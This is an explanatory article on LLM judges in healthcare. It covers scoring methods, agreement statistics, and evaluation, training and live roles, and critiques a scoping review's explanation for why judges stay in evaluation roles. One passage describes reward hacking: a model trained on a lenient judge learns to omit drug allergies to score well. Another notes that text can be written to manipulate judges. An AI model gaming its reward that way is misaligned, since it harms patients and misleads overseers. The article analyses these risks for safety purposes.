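# Why LLM judges in healthcare remain in evaluation roles, and whether missing safety criteria explain it

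## What is an LLM judge, and what can it be used for in healthcare?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that scores, compares, accepts or rejects another system's output. LLMs are programs that have learned statistical patterns from very large amounts of text and write by estimating which words are likely to come next. Hospitals and researchers use them to summarise patient records, draft letters, answer patients' questions and suggest diagnoses. Somebody has to check the results, and there are not enough clinicians to read them all. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026) describes the judge as a stand-in for the clinician, evaluating a summary or recommendation much as a human reviewer would.

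Besides evaluating other systems' work, such a judge could provide scores for training a medical model or for deciding whether a document reaches a doctor. Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, argue that healthcare has mostly limited LLM judges to evaluation because no framework sets out what is required to move beyond it safely.

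### Why clinical text is hard to score

A discharge summary records what happened in hospital and what remains to be done, so that the next doctor can take over. Unlike a multiple-choice exam, it has no answer key, and two good summaries of the same stay may share hardly a sentence. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases that a text shares with a reference text, so they can miss a one-word change that reverses the meaning. For example, "The scan showed no active cancer" and "the scan showed active cancer" overlap almost completely. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) points out that a good summary often includes a conclusion that appears nowhere in the notes in those words, and that overlap metrics give no credit for it.

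Omissions are even harder to assess, because whether a missing fact matters depends on who will read the summary. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) gives the example of a bone-density scan. If a consultant has recommended that the family doctor arrange the scan, a summary for the family doctor must mention it so that the scan gets arranged. The omission is much less serious if the consultant has already ordered the scan.

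Physicians can make distinctions like these, but slowly. The seven who tested that instrument took about ten minutes per evaluation, with notes of roughly 3,000 words per patient. Real charts can be far longer. One in five hospital patients arrives with a record about as long as *Moby-Dick*.

More detailed checking takes clinicians more time. In *VeriFact*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) examined whether each statement in the hospital-course summaries of 100 patients was supported by the patient's own record. Three clinicians labelled every one of the 13,290 statements, which took 1,618 hours, or about sixteen hours per patient. No hospital could repeat that work each time a supplier updates its model. By comparison, Croxford and colleagues' LLM judge scored a summary in 22 seconds for about five cents.

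### How a judge reaches a verdict

Judging begins with a task and a rubric, which is a list of criteria, often with points attached. The PDSQI-9, the instrument the seven physicians tested, is a rubric for summaries of patient notes. Its nine criteria include whether the summary is accurate, thorough, organised and succinct. Most are scored from 1 to 5, with a description of each score. For "thorough", a summary that omits nothing relevant scores 5. One "pertinent" omission, meaning a missing fact that could directly affect decisions about the patient's care, lowers the score to 3, and more than one lowers it to 1.

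Developers then write a prompt, the text that gives the model its instructions and material. Like the physicians, the judge in Croxford and colleagues' study received the patient's notes, the summary and the PDSQI-9. *DistillNote* (2025), which also concerns summaries of clinical notes, used a similar prompt and added a few worked examples to show the model how to score. For medical questions with a known answer, the prompt may include a reference answer instead of a rubric.

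The contents of the prompt limit which errors a judge can find. A judge that receives only the summary can assess its style and internal consistency, but cannot tell whether a fact from the chart is missing. Even a judge with access to the chart can miss omissions. VeriFact splits a text into single statements, searches the patient's record for relevant facts, and has an LLM label each statement as supported, not supported or not addressed. This can catch an invented diagnosis, but not an omitted fact, because an omission produces no statement to check, a limitation that Chung and colleagues acknowledge.

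The verdict may be a number, a label or a preference, often with a short explanation. Because an LLM can return different scores for the same prompt, developers sometimes run it repeatedly. Croxford and colleagues ran theirs seven times and took the median score.

The last step is to compare the judge with clinicians. The judge is a language model with the usual faults of one, so it needs its own validation, as *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) argues. Typically, clinicians score a sample of outputs with the same rubric, and researchers calculate how closely the two sets of scores match. Croxford and colleagues compared the median score from seven runs of the judge with the median score from seven physicians on 40 summaries held out for testing.

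*AI Consilium* (2026) recommends validating a judge separately on each criterion, because a single overall figure can hide that a judge matches physicians on one criterion but fails on another. Physicians also disagree with each other, so *DischargeBench* (2026), a test of systems that explain discharge instructions to patients, reports how well its physicians agreed and treats that as the ceiling for the judge.

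### Three formats

In **pointwise scoring**, the judge assesses one output at a time against fixed criteria, as in the PDSQI-9 example. The cost rises in proportion to the number of outputs.

In **pairwise comparison**, the judge sees two outputs for the same case and picks the better one. This suits qualities that people find easier to compare than to grade, such as the clarity of an explanation. But the number of comparisons grows quickly, and ranking ten systems against each other takes 45 pairs for every case. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, a separate review led from Florida, note that a judge may prefer whichever answer comes first, which is why some developers run each pair in both orders. The verdict is also only relative, so the judge still picks one of two summaries as better when both leave out the same allergy.

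**Agent-based evaluation** splits the assessment among several agents, each a model with its own instructions and a narrow job. One might check facts, another safety and a third the quality of communication, while a coordinating agent combines their findings. An agent's only job could be to compare the chart's allergy list with the summary. This approach takes three to ten times as much computation as pointwise scoring, according to the Pittsburgh review by Li and colleagues. In a jury of judges, by contrast, several models each carry out the whole assessment and then vote or average their scores.

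### How researchers measure agreement

Studies of LLM judges report their results in several measures, and the same judge can look good on one measure and useless on another. Suppose clinicians check 100 discharge summaries and find that 10 omit a drug allergy. Judge A passes all 100. Judge B flags 8 summaries, 6 of them correctly.

| Measure | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 90% | 94% |
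| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.63 |
| Sensitivity | 0% | 60% |
| F1 for "allergy missing" | 0 | 0.67 |

*Percentage agreement* is the share of cases in which the judge and clinicians give the same verdict. Judge A reaches 90% without detecting anything because most summaries are fine.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for agreement that would arise by chance. With *p*ₒ as the observed agreement and *p*ₑ as the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side uses each label, the formula is

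κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For Judge B, chance alone would give 83.6% agreement, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836), or 0.63. Kappa is usually well below the raw percentage. In *DischargeSim* (2025), a nurse and a physician chose between pairs of simulated discharge conversations and agreed 85.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.715.

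*Sensitivity* is the share of real problems that the judge catches. Judge B found six of ten, so its sensitivity is 60%. For rare but dangerous errors, sensitivity is often the first figure to check, and it can be low even when percentage agreement is high.

*F1* is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision, the share of the judge's alarms that are correct (six of eight for Judge B). A judge therefore cannot score well by flagging everything or almost nothing. Some studies report *macro F1*, which averages the F1 for each label. This gives Judge A a higher score, 0.47, because it does well on the summaries with nothing wrong.

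For graded scores, researchers often use the *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC), which compares the real differences between the summaries with the scatter between raters. A value near 1 means that the raters separate good summaries from bad ones in much the same way. The ICC depends on some spread in quality, without which raters can give similar scores and still fail to order the cases. In DischargeBench, physicians and the judge gave most conversations a 4 or a 5, so they agreed on the general level of quality but could not reliably rank one conversation against another.

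Agreement figures from different measures are not directly comparable. The physicians who tested the PDSQI-9 had an ICC of 0.867, but Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, was 0.575 for the same ratings. Part of the gap arises because this ICC describes the pooled scores of several raters, which are steadier than any one rater's scores.

### Three roles, and one missed allergy

Whatever its format, an LLM judge can serve in any of three roles, which differ in what happens to its verdict. In an *evaluation role*, the judge measures quality, and its verdict doesn't directly change a model or a patient's care. In a *training role*, another model learns from the judge's scores. In a *live role*, the judge's verdict blocks, releases, escalates or changes something during actual care.

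Li and colleagues at Pittsburgh illustrate why the difference matters with an example in which a judge gives a high score to a fluent discharge summary that omits a drug allergy documented in the chart. Suppose the drug is penicillin and the judge, using the PDSQI-9, gives the summary a 5 on "thorough" when it deserves a 3 at best.

**When an LLM judge is used for evaluation, a mistake produces a wrong score.** In a benchmark of 200 summaries, one overlooked allergy raises the average score for "thorough" by a hundredth of a point. If the judge routinely overlooks allergies, the error is larger, and a hospital that relies on the benchmark may buy the worse product. But the test summaries never reach a doctor, and researchers who discover the fault can rescore the whole set.

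**When a judge is used in training, its mistakes affect what the model learns.** Usually, the model writes many summaries, the judge scores them, and training makes the model more likely to write the kinds that score well. Here the incomplete summary gets full marks, so training does not favor summaries that include allergies. It may even favor leaving them out, because the same rubric rewards brevity. This would be reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without improving what the score is meant to measure. The model can then omit allergies for patients whose charts the judge never saw, and rescoring the old summaries would not fix the model.

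**In a live role, a judge's mistake can reach a patient.** Chung and colleagues suggest such a role for VeriFact, whose scores could determine whether software accepts a draft or rejects and revises it before a clinician sees it. If a judge passes the summary that omits the allergy, the next doctor may prescribe penicillin. The error may still be caught if the doctor asks about allergies, the pharmacy has its own record, or the patient speaks up. But these safeguards are outside the judge, and a doctor who knows that the summary has passed a check may look at it less closely.

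How close a system is to routine use is separate from its role. The Pittsburgh review labels a judge "research" if a study has validated it but it has gone no further, "demo" if it is publicly available as a demonstration, "prototype" if it has been tested but not released, and "deployed" if it is in regular operation. A judge that grades a hospital's summarising software every night is deployed, but it remains in an evaluation role as long as its scores are used only in a quality report. If the hospital starts using those scores to hold back individual summaries, the judge has moved into a live role.

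## What does the argument say, and what evidence does it rest on?

Li and colleagues at Pittsburgh report that about three quarters of the studies they found use LLM judges only for evaluation, and that none has gone beyond a prototype in training or autonomous decision-making. They argue that this "reflects not technical immaturity, but the absence of any framework" setting out what safe progression would require.

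The argument is that LLM judges in healthcare have stayed in evaluation roles because safety criteria are missing. A count of studies can support the claim that judges have stayed in those roles, provided the search was equally able to find studies of all three roles. No count can establish that missing criteria are the reason, because several causes would produce the same pattern.

Suppose a hospital uses an LLM judge to check discharge summaries for missing allergies, but only for a monthly quality report. The managers may limit it to that report because nobody can tell them what sensitivity is high enough. But the reason could also be that they know the judge misses four in ten of these omissions, or that their records software can't stop a summary from going out. All three cases would look the same in a table of published studies.

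### From 11,727 records to 49 studies

The Pittsburgh paper is a scoping review, a survey that maps what researchers have published on a topic without pooling the results into a single estimate. The team searched six databases of medical, scientific and engineering literature in June 2025 and again in January 2026, and found 11,727 records after removing duplicates. A keyword filter discarded 11,006. Reviewers screened the titles and abstracts of the remaining 721, and 33 studies eventually qualified. Another 16 came from following citations and from surveys of LLM judges outside medicine, for a total of 49.

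Li and colleagues sorted the 49 studies into three categories. In 37 studies (75.5%), the judge scored or compared outputs as a standalone tool. Three (6.1%) involved reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores. In the other nine (18.4%), the judge was part of a multi-agent system. The team also classed the studies by stage of use: 44 were research only, four were demonstrations or prototypes, and one was deployed.

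The study-by-study table behind these totals lists three demonstrations or prototypes, not four. It also has two entries for Croxford and colleagues with the same seven physicians and the same agreement figure, probably the preprint and journal versions of one study. Neither error changes the overall picture.

A larger problem is that the categories do not match the three roles. The "multi-agent" category describes how a system works internally, not what happens to the judge's verdict. For example, three of its nine studies present question-answering tools for aesthetic surgery, microsurgery and hand surgery. The judge in each study only scored the tool's answers, which is an evaluation role.

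### A search for evaluations

Every database search required a term for LLMs and some form of the word "evaluate". These words could appear in the title, abstract or keywords in MEDLINE and Embase, the two large medical databases, but had to appear in the title in the other four. The published search strings contain neither "judge" nor "reward", although the review's flow diagram lists "judge" as a search term. The team didn't search arXiv, the preprint server where machine-learning researchers usually post their work first, and relied on citations and earlier surveys to find preprints.

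This matters most for the training role. A team that uses an LLM judge's scores to train a model to write discharge summaries will probably name its paper after the model or the training method, and describe the judge in the methods. The abstract may well contain the word "evaluate", so a MEDLINE search would find the paper if it were indexed there, but MEDLINE often doesn't include papers from machine-learning conferences.

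The keyword filter also favored evaluation studies. It worked in thirteen steps, each adding records that the earlier steps had missed. The step for reward models and related training methods added 18 records and raised the healthcare total by only seven. The step for agreement between raters added 455 records and raised the healthcare total by 422. So almost three fifths of the 721 records the reviewers screened entered through a phrase typical of evaluation studies. Some training papers may have entered at an earlier step, so seven may not be a full count, but the imbalance is very large.

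The results from citation searching also suggest that the main search missed many relevant studies. The team kept 16 of the 82 records it looked at from outside the databases, or one in five, compared with fewer than one in twenty of the 721 database records.

The 75.5% is the share of evaluation studies in a sample that the team gathered mostly by searching for work on evaluation, so it is weak evidence of how common the training role is.

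### Three training studies, or perhaps one

The claim that no judge has gone beyond a prototype in training rests on the three studies classed as reinforcement learning, but at least one of them used its judge only for evaluation. In *Viability of Open Large Language Models for Clinical Documentation*, Heilmeyer, Böhringer and colleagues (2024) trained four models on physician-written reports to write the closing report of a visit to a German eye clinic. After training, Claude-v2, a commercial LLM, compared the models' reports with the physicians' own for 509 visits. No model learned from Claude's scores. The team used them to pick the best model, and two senior physicians then checked 102 of its reports.

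One of the remaining two is a Vietnamese health communication project with about 337,000 pairs of answers, which fits the training role. The other concerns reports on cardiac well-being, and Li and colleagues themselves note that it gives too little detail on how it used the judge in training.

Even three projects would be too few to support the conclusion. If a share *p* of all such training projects gets past the prototype stage, the chance that three picked at random all fall short is (1 − *p*)³, which drops to 5% when *p* reaches 0.63. Finding zero out of three is therefore compatible, at the usual 95% level, with as many as 63% of training projects getting past the prototype stage. Without the German study, the same calculation for two projects gives 78%. The real uncertainty is larger because the search did not pick projects at random.

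Li and colleagues describe their observations about subgroups as preliminary because the 49 studies are spread unevenly across the categories. They add no such caveat to their sentence about safe progression.

### The one deployed system

The review classes only one study as deployed, *Creating a biomedical knowledge base by addressing GPT inaccurate responses* (Darnell, Overall and colleagues, 2024). It describes GNQA, a question-answering service for genetics research that the team built and that anyone can use for free on GeneNetwork.org. GNQA retrieves relevant paragraphs from a library of 3,000 papers about aging, diabetes and research that used the team's genetics database. An LLM then writes an answer from those paragraphs, and GNQA lists the papers they came from.

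The judge is a separate tool called RAGAS, which uses an LLM to score batches of question-and-answer pairs. Among other things, it measures whether each answer is supported by the retrieved text and relevant to the question. By design, the relevance score does not measure whether the answer is correct. Darnell and colleagues used these scores to benchmark their service, alongside thumbs-up ratings from volunteers. No answer was withheld because of a score, and no patients were involved.

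So the answering service is deployed, while its judge remains in an evaluation role. But the review's supplement lists GNQA as the only deployed example in tier C, MedJUDGE's class for direct effects on patient care. The main text rates all 49 studies as low or moderate risk, which fits GNQA much better.

Once GNQA, the German study and the three surgical tools are classified correctly, at least 42 of the 49 studies (86%) use the judge for evaluation. Evaluation is therefore even more common in the review's sample than the review reports. The weakness in its argument comes from what the sample left out.

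### What published studies can show about practice

Even a representative sample of papers would be a poor guide to how hospitals and companies use LLM judges. Researchers tend to publish when they have validated a judge, whether or not anyone later uses it. A software supplier that builds a judge into its product has little reason to write a paper about it.

Li and colleagues themselves conclude that practical adoption "substantially exceeds" what appears in the peer-reviewed literature. They list companies that sell ready-made LLM judges, and mention commercial systems for prior authorisation (an insurer's approval of a treatment before it is given) and for checking the quality of clinical documents. They add that suppliers rarely disclose how they validated these products. If that is right, some judges may already have moved into more consequential roles without public evidence that they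 were ready. That would be a different problem from the one in the review's headline sentence.

The claim that judges stay in evaluation is also about change over time, but the review observed each study only once. Of the 49 studies, 36 date from 2025 or 2026, and the last search was in January 2026. A judge that researchers validated in autumn 2025 had only a few months to move into another role. The evidence would look the same whether the field was stuck or just new.

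There is good support for the narrower claim that published research on LLM judges in healthcare is mostly about evaluation, with little of it taking place in working clinics. Some of that support comes independently from a related field. Zhao (2026) reviewed healthcare systems that retrieve documents before they answer and found that the evidence came mainly from offline tests, with little coverage of safeguards for LLM judges in prospective studies or actual deployment. The broader claim that no judge has got past a prototype in training or live use doesn't follow from the 49 studies.

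### One explanation or three?

Li and colleagues give other explanations for the pattern besides the missing framework. In their discussion, they attribute the concentration in evaluation to "appropriate caution", since safety concerns call for thorough validation before a judge enters training or makes decisions. In their guidance for hospitals, they attribute the low rate of deployment to "appropriate institutional caution given the validation gaps". Their conclusion describes a performance ceiling. On complex reasoning tasks, judges agree with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other, and they argue that no judge design can get around this.

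The first two accounts can be combined if the missing framework is the root cause of the caution that keeps LLM judges in evaluation roles. On this reading, nobody has said which tests a judge must pass, so researchers run few of them, the evidence stays thin, and hospitals sensibly wait. The review does document thin evidence. Of its 49 studies, 36 reported no bias testing, and none examined whether a judge's scores remain stable over time.

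But the first step in that argument is weak. Li and colleagues point out that researchers outside medicine already have established protocols for several of these tests, such as swapping the order of two answers. They also list general techniques for making scores more reliable, none of which the 49 studies adopted. Healthcare researchers could have used these without waiting for a framework. It seems at least as likely that they skipped them because journals and conferences accepted their papers anyway. A medical framework would add a pass mark for a particular clinical use, which general protocols lack. That could matter a great deal to a hospital deciding whether to rely on a judge, but it hardly explains why researchers did not run the tests at all.

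The performance ceiling does not fit the chain. If two physicians disagree about whether a diagnosis was well reasoned, a framework can specify how much disagreement is acceptable, but it cannot eliminate it. At best, it could use the ceiling as a standard, for instance by requiring only that a judge agree with physicians as often as a second physician does. Whether that is safe depends on the errors behind the disagreement, which an average agreement rate doesn't show.

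The three accounts also lead to different expectations. If only criteria are missing, publishing good ones should move judges beyond evaluation roles fairly soon. If evidence is missing, criteria won't be enough, because someone must still pay for the tests and the judges must pass them. If the task sets the limit, judges may advance in structured work, such as checking whether a document is complete, but not in diagnostic reasoning.

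The phrase "not technical immaturity" is also hard to reconcile with problems that the same paper leaves open. Li and colleagues describe effective defence against text written to manipulate a clinical judge as an open research question. They consider it necessary to check for shared errors by validating a judge against other judges that learned from different data, but say that no study has yet done this. They also concede that MedJUDGE does not fully solve the problem of detecting omissions. A judge that cannot reliably notice a missing penicillin allergy is technically immature for that task, even if it is well documented.

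The phrase makes more sense if it means only that today's judges can match experts on some well-defined tasks. The claim would then be that those judges are ready and lack only a set of rules. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the review did not test it. The team's form for recording each study had fields such as clinical setting, judge model, validation and readiness for deployment, but none for why a judge remained in an evaluation role. The methods also included no interviews with hospitals, suppliers or regulators, so the explanation is the authors' interpretation of the pattern.

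### A larger review that did search arXiv

A separate review, led from Florida by Lingyao Li and colleagues, offers a partial check because it covers almost the same period and includes nearly three times as many studies.

| | Li and colleagues, Pittsburgh | Li and colleagues, Florida |
|---|---|---|
| Databases | MEDLINE, Embase, Scopus, Web of Science, ACM, IEEE | PubMed, Scopus, DBLP, OpenAlex, arXiv |
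| Words required | A term for LLMs and a form of "evaluate" | A phrase such as "LLM-as-a-judge" or "GPT as judge" |
| Period | January 2020 to January 2026 | January 2023 to February 2026 |
| Records without duplicates | 11,727 | 273 |
| Studies included | 49 | 134 |
| Stage of use recorded | Yes | No |

The Florida team searched titles and abstracts for the method's name, and 134 of the 273 records it found qualified. Roughly a third of these studies are arXiv preprints. The field was growing quickly, with seven of the studies dating from 2024, 81 from 2025, and 46 from the first two months of 2026.

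The review groups its studies by clinical subject. The largest group is clinical decision support (54 studies), followed by clinical text processing (28), medical knowledge and question answering (24), medical communication (22) and a few other topics (6). "Clinical decision support" here describes the system being assessed, not a live role for the judge. For instance, one study in this group used a judge to compare the diagnoses of 18 LLMs on past hospital admissions.

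The Florida review cannot be used to confirm or correct the figure of 75.5%, because it did not record the judge's role or its stage of use. It recorded 18 other details about each study, including the judge model, the technique and the agreement with experts. Ten studies used fine-tuning, meaning further training on specialised examples, but they are not examples of the training role because the judge itself received the training.

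The reference list contains papers that use rubrics or reinforcement learning to train models for medical tasks, including *Rubrics as Rewards*, *InfiMed-ORBIT* and *MediX-R1*. The first two appeared in July and October 2025, before the Pittsburgh team's last search, but neither is among the team's 49 studies. This is direct evidence that the Pittsburgh search missed relevant training work. The Florida search probably missed some too, because a paper that uses the term "reward model" or "verifier" for its judge may not contain any of the search phrases.

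The two reviews are closer on live use. Lingyao Li and colleagues say that most of the evidence is retrospective, based on archived cases and benchmarks. They would start with lower-risk jobs, such as screening documents and passing doubtful ones to a clinician. Before wider use, they recommend a period of shadow deployment, or "silent mode", in which the judge runs on real cases but clinicians don't see its output. If a judge is to influence clinical decisions, they think pragmatic trials, which test it under ordinary working conditions, may be necessary. Once the judge is in use, they want audit logs, a record of model versions, monitoring for changes in performance and regular revalidation.

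They list several obstacles, whereas the Pittsburgh team gives a single cause. They call clinical risk a major barrier, partly because an overly favourable verdict can give false reassurance about an unsafe text. A judge that works in one hospital may fail in another that has different patients, records or languages. They also report technical weaknesses, such as judges that reward fluent writing despite factual errors. They expect cost, speed, privacy and fit with existing workflows to decide whether judges are adopted, although few studies report on these factors. They end by asking the field to establish which validation standards should apply, so missing standards are on their list too. But a hospital could have clear standards and still find that the judge is too slow, or that privacy rules forbid sending it patient records.

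### Three tests of the explanation

Since neither review collected evidence on causes, the explanation needs other tests. Three questions would help to separate missing criteria from the alternatives.

The Pittsburgh explanation requires that some judges are good enough for training or live use but are not used there. If judges still make too many dangerous errors for those roles, their absence needs no further explanation. Deciding what counts as "good enough" seems to require the very criteria that are supposed to be missing, but a judge can instead be compared with what would happen without it. For a discharge summary, that might be a review by a second physician, or more often no second check. A judge that catches half of the missing allergies and raises few false alarms could improve on no check, but it would be a poor replacement for a careful reader. Whether a judge is good enough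 will therefore depend on the task and the role, and an average over all healthcare uses would hide these differences.

If the lack of agreed safety criteria were enough to keep LLM judges in evaluation roles, they should rarely be used in other roles even where nobody demands such criteria. A university laboratory or an AI company can train a medical model on a judge's scores without asking any hospital for permission, and suppliers can build judges into products that no regulator reviews. If judges turn out to be common in these settings, the lack of criteria can matter only where someone has to approve the next step and answer for the result, as in a hospital. Their use would show that developers can go ahead without agreed criteria, though not that the judges are safe, and the more urgent problem may be that judges move into new roles too easily.

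**Does progress follow once somebody writes the criteria down?** This is the most direct test, and also the slowest. MedJUDGE dates only from April 2026, so a lack of results from it would prove little so far. Criteria that hospitals, regulators or professional bodies wrote earlier for similar software give a longer record. Models also keep improving, so a judge that enters live use in 2026 may do so because of a better model rather than new criteria. The ideal comparison is between similar judges over the same period in hospitals with and without written criteria. The criteria must also be ones that a hospital can meet and that the people who approve software accept. If judges still don't advance under those conditions, the cause must be something else, such as the cost of the required tests or the question of who is liable when a judge passes a bad summary.

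## Are LLM judges accurate enough to be given more responsibility?

LLM judges are probably accurate enough for some narrow tasks. At the Mayo Clinic, a judge that compared a chatbot's answers with approved guidance caught nine in ten of the answers that physicians considered wrong. But at a German university hospital, replacing expert panels with a judge would have changed more than half of the ratings. The Pittsburgh review's phrase "not technical immaturity" therefore applies to only some tasks.

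The best argument that LLM judges are accurate enough is that physicians also disagree with each other, and on several large tests judges agree with physicians about as well as physicians do among themselves. But an average agreement rate is weak evidence about whether a judge makes rare and dangerous errors or shares mistakes with the system it assesses. Most studies of medical judges have not looked for either.

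### One scale, several measures

In their review, Li and colleagues at Pittsburgh sort published results by type of task. They report agreement of 0.82–0.93 for structured tasks such as documentation, 0.64–0.79 for semi-structured ones such as summaries and reports, and 0.47–0.71 for complex reasoning about diagnosis or safety. The review's supplement shows which figures each range is based on.

| Task | Reported range | Figures for the studies in that group |
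|---|---|---|
| Structured | 0.82–0.93 | ICC of 0.818; agreement of 82.2% and 92.4%; "93.1% usable" |
| Semi-structured | 0.64–0.79 | Correlations from 0.57 to 0.79; kappa of 0.74; average error of 0.62–0.89 points |
| Complex reasoning | 0.47–0.71 | ICC of 0.47; macro F1 from 0.57 to 0.71; agreement of 64–68% |

These numbers can't be compared directly. Average error is the only measure in the table for which lower is better. The "93.1% usable" comes from the German eye-clinic study and appears to be the share of model-written reports that physicians could use, which would measure the model that wrote the reports rather than the judge. Elsewhere, the review gives a range of 0.47–0.90 for diagnostic reasoning, but the 0.90 matches the result of a study that compared AI systems with each other and had no human raters.

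The Florida review by Li and colleagues reports the measures separately. Percentage agreement with experts ranged from 66% to 96% in 13 studies, with a median of 83%. Kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.88 in ten studies, and correlations from 0.40 to 0.94 in 13. In this review too, judges tended to do better on well-defined tasks. For example, agreement was 89% for checking facts in hospital-course summaries and 73% for rating mental-health counselling. The Pittsburgh pattern is therefore plausible, but its exact ranges are of little use to a hospital deciding whether to rely on a judge.

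A judge's measured accuracy also depends on the reference it is compared with. In one study in the Florida review, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

### HealthBench and MedHELM

Two large benchmarks supply most of the evidence that judges match physicians on harder tasks. HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, tests how well models respond in health conversations. Each test case is a conversation that ends with a message from the user, plus a rubric that physicians wrote for that case. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, who adapted part of it for Japan, describe the scoring. Every criterion carries points, positive for desirable content and negative for errors or safety risks. An LLM judge decides whether the response meets each one, and the score for the case is

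score = (sum of points for all criteria met) / (sum of all positive points)

Suppose a parent asks about a rash that appeared after a child's first dose of penicillin. A rubric might give 7 points for advising the parent to stop the drug and call a doctor, 5 for asking about breathing problems, 3 for plain language, and −8 for suggesting an antihistamine so that the child can finish the course. A plainly worded response that gives the right advice and suggests the antihistamine, but doesn't ask about breathing problems, would score (7 + 3 − 8) / 15, or 0.13. If the judge overlooked the dangerous suggestion, the score would rise to 0.67. A model's overall score is its average across cases, limited to the range from 0 to 1.

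To test GPT-4.1, the benchmark's judge, OpenAI had physicians make the same decisions on 34 criteria of general importance. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed the resulting 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians. The judgments cover 29,511 combinations of a conversation, a response and a criterion, most of which two physicians graded. GPT-4.1 reached a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians. That is well below a perfect score of 1, but far above the score of about 0.44 that a judge would get by always answering "met", given that the physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time.

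The Pittsburgh review reports ranges of 0.572–0.706 between model and physicians and 0.569–0.730 between physicians. (The first range ends just below the overall figure of 0.709, so the two must come from different calculations.)

MedHELM, a benchmark that covers many medical tasks, uses GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Llama 3.3 as a jury. Its developers compared the jury with 49 clinicians from 14 specialties at four institutions. According to the Pittsburgh review, the jury's ICC with clinicians was 0.47, and the clinicians' ICC with each other was 0.43. The jury agreed with clinicians at least as well as another clinician would have, but both levels of agreement are low.

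### Matching divided experts

These results underlie the performance ceiling that Li and colleagues at Pittsburgh describe. If the researchers are right, a judge that reaches this ceiling cannot improve further. But two judges can seem to match physicians equally well and still differ greatly in safety.

Suppose two physicians each grade 100 answers and agree on 80. Judge X matches their verdict on all 80 and sides with each physician on half of the other 20, so it agrees with each of them 90% of the time. Judge Y does the same on the disputed answers but gets ten of the 80 wrong. Its agreement with each physician is (70 + 10) / 100, or 80%, the same rate at which the physicians agree with each other. By the usual comparison, Judge Y performs like a physician, even though it contradicted both physicians on ten answers where they agreed.

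The example also shows how a judge can agree with physicians more often than physicians agree with each other, without knowing more medicine than they do. It only has to give the verdict most physicians would give.

The relevant measure is therefore how a judge performs when experts agree. In HealthBench, physicians split on 22.5% of the combinations, and Borgohain and Mariathas found that most splits concerned borderline responses. Disagreement was 1.9% for responses that nearly all physicians passed and 38.5% for the group with the lowest pass rates. This pattern partly results from their method, which measured quality and disagreement from the same votes. Very little of the variation came from individual physicians being strict or lenient. An overall macro F1 mixes these borderline responses with clear ones, so it cannot distinguish Judge X from Judge Y.

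Better test cases could raise the ceiling somewhat by reducing disagreement. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when a test conversation lacked necessary context or was ambiguously worded, while real medical uncertainty made no measurable difference. However, Borgohain and Mariathas estimate that missing context and ambiguous wording explain only about 3% of the variation.

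Some researchers use physicians' agreement to set a pass mark for LLM judges. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) compares its automated grader with three senior physicians on 159 items. The grader passes if its macro F1 is no lower than the bottom quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95% confidence interval includes their average. The second condition is easier for a mediocre grader to meet in a smaller study, because the confidence interval is wider.

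LLM judges must also be compared with experts in the relevant field. A study in the Pittsburgh review compared them with 20 specialists and 20 lay people on questions about diet and mental health. The judges agreed with the lay people 80% of the time and with the specialists 64–68% of the time.

### A judge for surgical patients' questions

The best evidence that LLM judges are ready for more responsibility comes from *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026). Between March and August 2026, 112 surgical patients at two Mayo Clinic sites had 1,285 exchanges with a chatbot that answers questions about preparing for and recovering from procedures. The chatbot should decline questions on other subjects, such as insurance. Two physicians independently classified each exchange by whether the question was in scope and whether the chatbot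 had handled it properly. They settled disagreements by discussion, with a third physician if necessary.

The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, followed the same steps. It received the question, the answer, the patient's procedure and relevant extracts from approved guidance, and had access to a separate clinical knowledge base. The team had refined the judge's prompt on 132 simulated questions and didn't change it during the test. The judge ran after the fact and had no effect on care.

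The judge chose the same one of four categories as the physicians in 93.1% of exchanges, with a kappa of 0.852. It flagged 322 (90.2%) of the 357 responses that the physicians considered incorrect and passed the other 35. It also flagged 50 of the 928 responses that the physicians had accepted. It flagged half of those 50 as relevant but incomplete or not specific enough, so some of these false alarms may have been fair criticism.

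Without a judge, 28% of the responses that patients received were wrong. If the Mayo Clinic had used the judge in a live role to hold back every response it flagged, 35 of the 913 released responses (3.8%) would have been wrong. The judge would also have caused 50 acceptable responses to be withheld or sent to a clinician. This judge looks good enough for at least a trial in a live role, compared with having no judge.

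The main gap in the evidence is that the headline figures do not show how serious the judge's missed errors were. "Incorrect" covers everything from a vague answer to a failure to send someone to the emergency department. The same Gemini model also wrote the answers, so the judge may share some of the chatbot's weaknesses. Collaco and colleagues recommend using the judge for screening and having physicians review uncertain or safety-sensitive cases.

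### German clinical documents

The strongest case against giving LLM judges more responsibility is in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026). The team tested six open-weight models, which a hospital can run on its own computers, on documents from University Hospital Essen. The models ranged from 24 to 235 billion parameters. The team tried a basic prompt, one with detailed scoring rules and one with worked examples, and also combined three of the models by majority vote.

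Clinicians had already assessed four sets of documents:

- 105 summaries of radiology, pathology and surgery reports, which three or four clinicians scored on seven criteria
- 97 summaries of nursing records, with at least four raters and ten criteria
- 35 pairs of discharge summaries, one by a person and one by a model, which four clinicians compared on five criteria
- 710 sections of letters explaining cancer findings to patients, in which two oncologists marked errors

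The team compared the judges with the clinicians' median score, their majority preference, or any major or critical error that either oncologist had marked.

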